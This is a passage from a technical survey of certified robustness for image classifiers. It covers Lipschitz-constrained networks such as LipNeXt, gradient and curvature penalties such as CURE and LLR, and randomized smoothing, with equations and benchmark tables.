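Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm sums the squares of the entries. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step, 0.995 after two and 0.99997 after three. But only a few of these steps are practical after each training update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. The matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so there is no strict limit on L.

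**Parameterisation.** This method computes the weights from an unconstrained matrix θ, using a formula whose output always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The optimiser updates θ instead of the weights. In the table, A stands for θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

| Method | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖₂ | Largest singular value is 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
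| Skew-exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal |
| Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) | Each column i of θ, divided by √(Σⱼ\|θᵀθ\|ᵢⱼ) | No singular value above 1 |

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become 1, 0.1 and 0.01. This bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, but the layer now greatly shrinks inputs along two of its three singular directions. The Cayley and exponential formulas avoid this by producing orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. In the 2 × 2 case, the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is a rotation whose angle is the off-diagonal entry of A. AOL divides each column of the weight matrix by a larger number when it overlaps with other columns. Its matrices need not start out orthogonal, but training tends to make them nearly so.

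Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and a method such as the Cayley transform can then make each matrix orthogonal. The network has to transform its data to the frequency domain and back at every layer, even after training.

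**A different optimiser.** Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all matrices. The 2 × 2 rotations, for instance, form a circle, and an ordinary gradient step leaves the circle in a straight line. Manifold optimisation turns by an angle instead. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η is the step size, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(W^\top G - G^\top W\big)\Big).$$

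The bracket is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. The network needs no special formula when it runs. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update for convolution weights.

The proof also depends on the software. Many programs estimate ‖W‖₂ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction W stretches most. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit in which Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the code of GloRo, a published Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though the model had adversarial examples within that distance.

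### Rewarding margin during training

A small L doesn't guarantee large certificates, since a network that gives every class almost the same score has a very small Lipschitz constant and certifies almost nothing. A network with L = 1 also can't increase its margins by scaling up its logits, as an ordinary network can. If it correctly classifies two images of different classes that are a distance d apart, their margins add up to at most √2 d.

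The loss must therefore penalize small margins explicitly. To certify a radius of ε, the margin must be at least √2 Lε, so a simple choice is the hinge loss max(0, √2 Lε − m). Another is to subtract √2 Lε from the correct class's logit before computing cross-entropy. With L = 1 and ε = 0.424, the correct class's logit must then exceed every other logit by 0.6 to remain the largest after the subtraction. Prach and Lampert, who developed AOL, added a temperature that divides the logits. According to Brau and colleagues, raising it improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

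Later losses are more selective. EMMA applies the full margin to the closest rival class instead of to all classes equally. The loss used for BRONet, a leading 2025 network, puts less weight on images whose margins already exceed the target, much as the hinge in MMA training excludes margins above its threshold.

### How LipNeXt works

Lipschitz networks long remained small, and enlarging them brought little benefit. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, blame the cost of keeping the layers orthogonal. Their network drops convolutions altogether, so that it can use manifold optimisation throughout. It represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. One block does the following:

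1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all its channels, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one-sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, and the other three-quarters of the channels stay put.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ to undo the first mixing, then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a constant to each channel.
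5. Take the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. After the last block, the network reduces each channel to its L2 norm over all positions, an operation that also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The shifts replace convolution as the means of moving information between positions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not preserve distances, since it would turn a pattern of alternating +1 and −1 into zeros. Without shifts, a LipNeXt network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also reduced accuracy, to 79.0%, probably because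 the network lost information about position.

The matrix exponential in each update still takes substantial computation. In large networks the updates are small, so a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough. When the exponent A has a norm below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2, and the first omitted term has a norm of at most about 0.00002. It uses more terms for larger updates. The errors still accumulate, so at the end of each epoch the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Removing this correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 to 1.6 points. The optimiser also regularly goes back several steps and applies half of their combined update, which steadies training.

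LipNeXt trains quickly because it uses a 16-bit number format. A one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-parameter BRONet. Brau and colleagues caution that, with this format, whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. The theorem applies to matrices that are exactly orthogonal, so a fully rigorous certificate would have to account for rounding errors.

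### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually refers to ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. Hu and colleagues report these figures:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
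| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet layers | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, 108/255, three points above the better LipNeXt network. But its clean accuracy is about ten points lower, and it certifies less at both smaller radii. SLL, a related design with skip connections, follows the same pattern. The type of layer may not be the main reason, since Prach and Lampert's temperature parameter produces the same trade-off.

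Enlarging LipNeXt without extra data improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training. Adding generated images to the training data fixed the problem and raised certified accuracy far more than the architecture did. With these images, networks using seven other methods of controlling L reached certified accuracies of 52.2% to 54.5% at radius 108/255. LipNeXt reached 55.8%, a modest gain for a network six to nine times as large, although its clean accuracy is much better.

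These radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations of up to 1.74 in ℓ2 length. A certified ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers an ℓ∞ budget of just under 2/255.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
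|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's gain of eight points at a radius of 1 is impressive, but it has two billion parameters and the network it is compared with has 51 million. At 36/255, LipNeXt, which was trained without generated images, is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with them. Size does seem to help. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at around 64 blocks. Even so, the best network certifies fewer than a quarter of ImageNet test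 images at a radius of 1.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing equally, as the two leading approaches to certification against ℓ2 perturbations. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input, while a Lipschitz network needs only one run per image and its guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling.

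### Can a tightly bounded network be expressive enough?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that multiplying layer bounds rules out functions that a classifier may need. Their example is the absolute value, |x|, whose slope is never steeper than 1. The natural way to build it from ReLUs is

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

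The first layer's ℓ∞ operator norm is 1 and the second layer's is 2, so the product bound is 2. A certified radius based on this bound would be half as large as it should be.

Huster and colleagues measure how much a function bends along a line by adding the sizes of its slopes at the two far ends to the total change in slope between them. For |x| this is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. They prove that this measure is at most 2k for a ReLU network with a product bound of k in ℓ∞, so a network that computes |x| must have a product bound of at least 2, however its weights are arranged. Functions that bend more often need larger product bounds. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no ReLU network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely along the whole line.

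Their experiments fit this explanation. On handwritten digits, a stronger penalty on the product bound enlarged the certified region at first, then stopped helping while clean accuracy fell. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. Images of different classes are usually far enough apart to allow much larger certificates, so the data did not cause the limit.

The best response is to change the activation function. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is known as MaxMin and turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the outputs, so it preserves the vector's length, whereas ReLU sets every negative value to zero. According to the paper, ReLU also weakens the gradient during backpropagation,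 a problem MaxMin avoids.

MaxMin can build |x| with no slack at all in ℓ2:

1. Multiply x by 1/√2 and by −1/√2. This layer has a norm of 1.
2. Sort the pair, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Multiply the first by 1/√2 and the second by −1/√2, and add them. This layer also has a norm of 1, and the result is |x|.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) also credits GroupSort with removing the limit that ReLU imposes. LipNeXt takes absolute values instead, which is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation, since max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the best mix of absolute values beat MaxMin by about half a point.

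ReLU can also work if a skip connection and its block are bounded together. For example, x + 2 ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so x = −3 gives −3 + 6 = 3. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but bounding the two parts separately gives 1 + 2 = 3. Layers such as SLL are proved to have a constant of at most 1 as a whole. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks of this general kind can approximate any function with a single output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anil and colleagues have a similar theorem for GroupSort, but in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many logits. The original objection therefore no longer applies to modern designs, though nobody has proved that they can represent every classifier one might want.

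### Attention has no global bound

Many of the strongest image networks are transformers, whose attention layers are hard to bound this way. An attention layer receives a list of tokens, here patches of the image, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. It computes the weights from products between tokens, so doubling the input makes these products four times as large. Unlike the fixed weights of a linear layer, these weights depend on the same input they multiply. The rate at which the output changes can therefore grow without limit as the input grows, so no single L holds for all inputs.

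An attention layer has a Lipschitz bound if its inputs can't exceed a given size. One bound that Luo and colleagues review is about 54 for 196 token vectors of length at most 1, with all the weight terms set to 1. Over twelve such layers, the bounds would multiply to more than 10²⁰, which is far too large for a useful certificate.

Luo and colleagues describe three attempts to tame attention:

- L2 attention, from Kim and colleagues in 2021, computes the weights from squared distances between tokens instead of products. Its bound no longer depends on the size of the input, but it still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n log n.
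- LipsFormer, from Qi and colleagues in 2023, first rescales the vectors that it compares to length 1. It also replaces the usual normalisation layer, which can magnify changes without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. The known bound for its attention grows as n².
- JaSMin, from Yudin and colleagues in 2025, adds a penalty on how sharply the attention weights respond to the products. This lowers the bound near the training data and gives no global guarantee.

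LipsFormer was designed mainly to make training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt has the overall architecture of modern transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

### The law of robustness

Smoothness may also require a much larger network than accuracy does. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values and a partly random label. Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

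$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A counting argument explains the formula. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all the data, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian noise. Under this assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant L has about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least nd/L².

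For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. The larger networks in the CIFAR-10 table have parameter counts of that order, but this is weak evidence because the theorem doesn't specify its constants and photographs don't satisfy its assumptions exactly. The theorem also concerns fitting the random part of the labels, which a good classifier doesn't need to do.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any data in a bounded region and get a weaker bound of √(n/p). They also prove that L must be at least about n^(1/d), however large the network is. For CIFAR-10 this second bound is 1.004, so it matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in the number of input values. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to common classification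 losses.

The law of robustness sets a minimum size for a smooth network, but ordinary training can still make a large network fragile, as Vardi and colleagues found with wide two-layer networks.

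## Local smoothness through gradients and curvature

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change at every possible input, including random noise that it will never need to classify. Other defences aim for smoothness only near the training images, by adding a penalty that is large when the loss changes quickly around an image. This penalty constrains the network less elsewhere and usually takes less computation than adversarial training. However, it gives no certificate, because the loss may be less smooth around a test image than around the training images.

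### Slope and curvature

Near an image x, a second-order expansion approximates the loss after a perturbation δ:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. H is the Hessian, a table of how each of those slopes changes as each pixel changes. Along any one direction only two numbers matter, the slope and the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the curvature is 20. Over a distance of 0.5, the loss rises by

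$$0.1\times0.5 + \tfrac12\times20\times0.5^2 = 0.05 + 2.5.$$

A penalty that removed the slope entirely would still leave 2.5 of the 2.55. With two classes, the prediction changes when the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.69. Starting from a loss near zero, an attacker reaches that threshold at a distance of 0.258. Removing the slope increases this distance to only 0.263, while removing the curvature increases it to 6.9.

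Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this into a general bound for ℓ2 perturbations. If the loss can rise by c before the prediction changes, and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, the smallest successful perturbation r* satisfies

$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

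The bound shrinks as either the gradient or the curvature grows. It is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction, and it holds only where the quadratic approximation holds.

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero at almost every point, even if the slope changes sharply between pieces. Researchers therefore measure curvature over a finite distance, by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

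### Penalising the input gradient

The oldest of these penalties targets only the slope of the loss, L. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s to help networks do better on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), training networks to minimise L + λ‖∇ₓL‖². Training uses double backpropagation, in which one pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and another computes how each weight affects that gradient's size. On small images of digits and letters, the networks resisted adversarial examples built against other networks, but they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks.

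A small loss gradient can also be misleading, because a very confident network has a loss gradient near zero even when its logits change steeply with the input. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured this in an ordinary ImageNet network. The few images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps of PGD had an average gradient size of 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the rest, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

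Jacobian penalties avoid the problem by targeting the slopes of the logits. The Jacobian is the table of those slopes, with 10 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image, and it doesn't shrink just because the network is confident. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed a penalty of this kind in 2017. But Finlay and Oberman (2019) point out in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that small slopes help only if the score margins stay large. Dividing every logit by 10 makes the Jacobian ten times smaller without changing any decisions. Their guarantee requires a large margin, a small gradient and a small error in the linear approximation.

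Finlay and Oberman also made the gradient penalty practical for large networks, where double backpropagation is slow. They compute the gradient once, scale it to a direction d of length 1, and then treat d as fixed. The penalty is the square of an estimated slope s, which comes from the loss at two points a distance h apart:

$$s = \frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}.$$

This needs only two ordinary backward passes. Because the step has a finite length, the estimate also includes a small effect from curvature. In the example above, a step of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

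Training with Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty took about 33 hours on ImageNet with four graphics processors, compared with 20 hours for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, it took less than half the time of adversarial training. At 8/255, the gradient penalty left 41.3% accuracy under the best of four attacks, compared with 54.0% for adversarial training, though Finlay and Oberman call the two methods competitive. On ImageNet, the correct class stayed among the network's top five for 47.2% of images at 2/255, but for only 4.1% at 8/255.

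### Curvature regularisation (CURE)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues arrived at their defence by studying how adversarial training changes the loss. When they fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, the loss curved much less around test images, and simple attacks then worked almost as well as complex ones. Under perturbations of up to 4/255, the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy against FGSM and 56.9% against 20 steps of PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

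Their method, CURE, tries to produce the same flatness directly. The full Hessian of one CIFAR-10 image has over nine million entries, so CURE checks a single direction z, the one that FGSM would use, and penalises the change in the gradient along it:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2.$$

A single direction accounts for much of the curvature because only a few directions are highly curved, and the gradient lies close to the most curved one. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

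After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty, two networks kept 36.3% and 41.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8% on the same architectures. AutoAttack later reduced the CURE figures to 33.7% and 38.5%. This drop of about three points was similar to the drop for the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues. CURE's robustness was therefore mostly real, but lower than adversarial training's.

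### Local linearity regularisation

CURE looks at one short step, while an attacker can use the whole budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measure the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes anywhere within ε:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

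In the one-dimensional example, γ is 2.5. The loss can change by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, so local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds both terms to the training loss. Finding the worst δ requires a search like PGD's, but a short one is enough.

Adversarial training does not make a network robust if the search for perturbations is too short. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one or two steps of PGD, γ, which measures how far the loss departs from linearity near an input, was around 10, and their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Training had made the loss so nonlinear that short attacks missed the damaging perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack rose to about 46%. A network trained with a two-step search to minimise γ alongside the ordinary loss reached 44.5%.

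The table compares four methods on one architecture with a smooth activation function, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

The LLR network later kept 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack. It was the only non-random model in AutoAttack's original tests whose accuracy did not fall below the reported figure. LLR's lead over other methods is less certain, because the published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, kept 52.58% in Qin and colleagues' own test.

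On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy after 7 hours of training, and adversarial training kept 39.7% after 36 hours on the same hardware. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 images and leave out the strongest attack, which was too slow to run against 1,000 classes. That attack probably wouldn't have reversed the result, because on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy more for adversarial training than for LLR. At 16/255, both methods kept only about 6%.

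### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that penalising the gradient alone can work surprisingly well, although it should do badly if curvature is the greater danger. They trained Swin-B, an ImageNet transformer, on clean images only, with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the model was 51.58% accurate, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Training took about 63% as much computation, and clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 77.78% against 77.20%.

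The activation function explains much of the difference from earlier results. Transformers generally use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped activation functions in a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Activation function | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU (also smooth) | 30.58% | 33.40% |

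Training reduces the penalty using derivatives of the slopes with respect to the weights. A ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so these derivatives don't reflect the jump when a unit switches on or off. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually and the derivatives include that change. The finite-difference penalty may have worked with ReLU on CIFAR-10 because a finite step can cross some of the jumps.

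The smooth architecture presumably also keeps the curvature moderate, though not negligible. The gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training was 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if curvature caused the remaining errors, since its effect grows with the square of the distance. The comparison is a little unfair at the smaller budgets, because the adversarially trained network was trained against perturbations of 4/255.

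Smooth activations can help adversarial training too. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50 and raised its ImageNet accuracy under 200 steps of PGD from 33.0% to 42.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy. To find out why, they kept ReLU to compute predictions but used the slopes of a smooth function to compute gradients. Doing this only for the training attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points, because the attack found harder examples. Doing it only for the weight updates added 2.8 points, and doing both added 3.9. Using the smooth function for predictions as well brought the gain to 5.7.

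These gains are much larger than the one or two points in the table above, probably because Xie and colleagues trained against a single-step attack, which depends heavily on one good gradient, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used three steps. Their training recipes also differed in other ways, so this explanation is not certain.

Making activation functions too smooth can reduce adversarial robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied this derivative across two architectures, three kinds of adversarial training and two datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Standard SiLU has a value of 0.5, so it is smoother than the best functions they found. They attribute the poor results below 4 to networks being unable to represent complicated enough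 functions. That seems doubtful, because their sharpness setting α only rescales each activation function, f_α(x) = f₁(αx)/α, and a network could cancel the change by rescaling its weights. The optimum more likely reflects how training proceeds. Yu and colleagues also ran training only once per setting, and they explain the result using curvature with respect to the weights, not the pixels.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proves, under idealised assumptions, that training with a larger learning rate lowers curvature in the pixels as well as the weights. In the paper's experiments, explicit curvature penalties took about four times as much computation. But the goal was to stabilise gradient-based explanations of a network's decisions, and stable explanations don't guarantee stable decisions.

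### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but that doesn't prove that low curvature makes networks robust. CURE is a more direct test, because it lowers curvature without training the network to label attacked images. It raised one network's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 30%, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that low curvature improves robustness and is not just a by-product. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, 2022) builds low curvature into the architecture with a smooth activation function and a normalisation layer of limited sensitivity. These networks were also more robust than standard ones, with similar accuracy on clean images.

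None of these experiments changes curvature alone. CURE cost its smaller network almost 14 points of clean accuracy, so much else about the network must have changed. Penalising γ affects the slope as well. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues prove that, apart from an approximation error,

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{2\gamma/p_y},$$

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. A small γ therefore forces the slope term to be small too, at least on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly.

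Low curvature is not sufficient for robustness. A linear classifier's score has no curvature, yet the one tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified almost every FGSM example because its slope was too steep for its margins. Low curvature also doesn't fully explain the success of adversarial training. CURE produced a curvature profile very similar to that of adversarial fine-tuning, but its robust accuracy was several points below that of full adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from effects beyond the second-order approximation, or from poorly tuned settings.

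The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising gradient size. The model kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would not be expected from slope and curvature alone. The experiments support a causal role for curvature, but only together with a small slope and an adequate margin.

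### Straight representations

Researchers also use "curvature" for how much a network's internal representations change direction over a sequence of inputs. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) show a network the frames of a video in order and record one layer's outputs for each frame as a list of numbers x_t. They then measure the angle between successive changes, x_t − x_{t−1} and x_{t+1} − x_t. If the outputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the path is straight and the angle is 0°. If they end at (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90°.

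This measure of straightness involves no loss, label or attack. Straightness can't guarantee robustness, because multiplying a layer's outputs by 1,000 would make the layer 1,000 times as sensitive to its input without changing any angle.

Straightness and robustness are still related in practice. Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter representations than ordinary ones, and CIFAR-10 networks that straightened more tended to be more accurate under attack. The pattern nearly disappeared in networks that label every pixel of an image, where adversarial training reduced the angles only slightly. VOneNet, whose first layer is modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, is reportedly more robust than standard networks, but the path is more curved in its later layers than in the original pixels. Harrington and colleagues therefore suggest that straightness comes from adversarial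 training rather than from robustness itself.

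## Randomized smoothing and stability under noise

Penalties on gradients and curvature make the loss smoother near the training images, but they give no guarantee for a new image. Randomized smoothing gives one, and it works with any network, however large or steep. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no small perturbation can change the result.

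Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as a certified defence and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but their guarantee understated how robust the classifier was. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

### The smoothed classifier

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise η is added to the image:

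$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Randomized smoothing adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194. The certified perturbations have lengths of around 1, so the noise masks them.

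Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g makes the same prediction under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

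### Why the certificate holds

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Adding δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that the base classifier f assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so the certificate has to cover the classifier with that share whose share of A falls most after the shift.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies this classifier. The shift makes points on the far side of the image, away from δ, less likely and points in the direction of δ more likely. The worst classifier therefore assigns class A to everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image, and the shift moves the centre of the cloud ‖δ‖ closer to it. The probability of class A falls to

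$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example, class A keeps at least 75% of the vote under a perturbation of length 0.3, but may have only 50% at 0.64. With more classes, the same argument gives a lower bound for A and an upper bound for each rival, and the two bounds meet at R.

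R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, because the base classifier could be the worst case among those with these probabilities. If f is a linear two-class classifier, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Deep networks are not linear, so the true radius of a smoothed network may be larger than R.

The result can also be expressed as a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base network's own constant. Noise thus gives the kind of bound that Lipschitz networks get from their layers. But nobody can compute the smoothed probabilities of a deep network exactly.

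### Sampling, certifying and abstaining

Cohen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger, separate set of copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and use one minus that bound as the upper bound on p_B.
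4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise, abstain.

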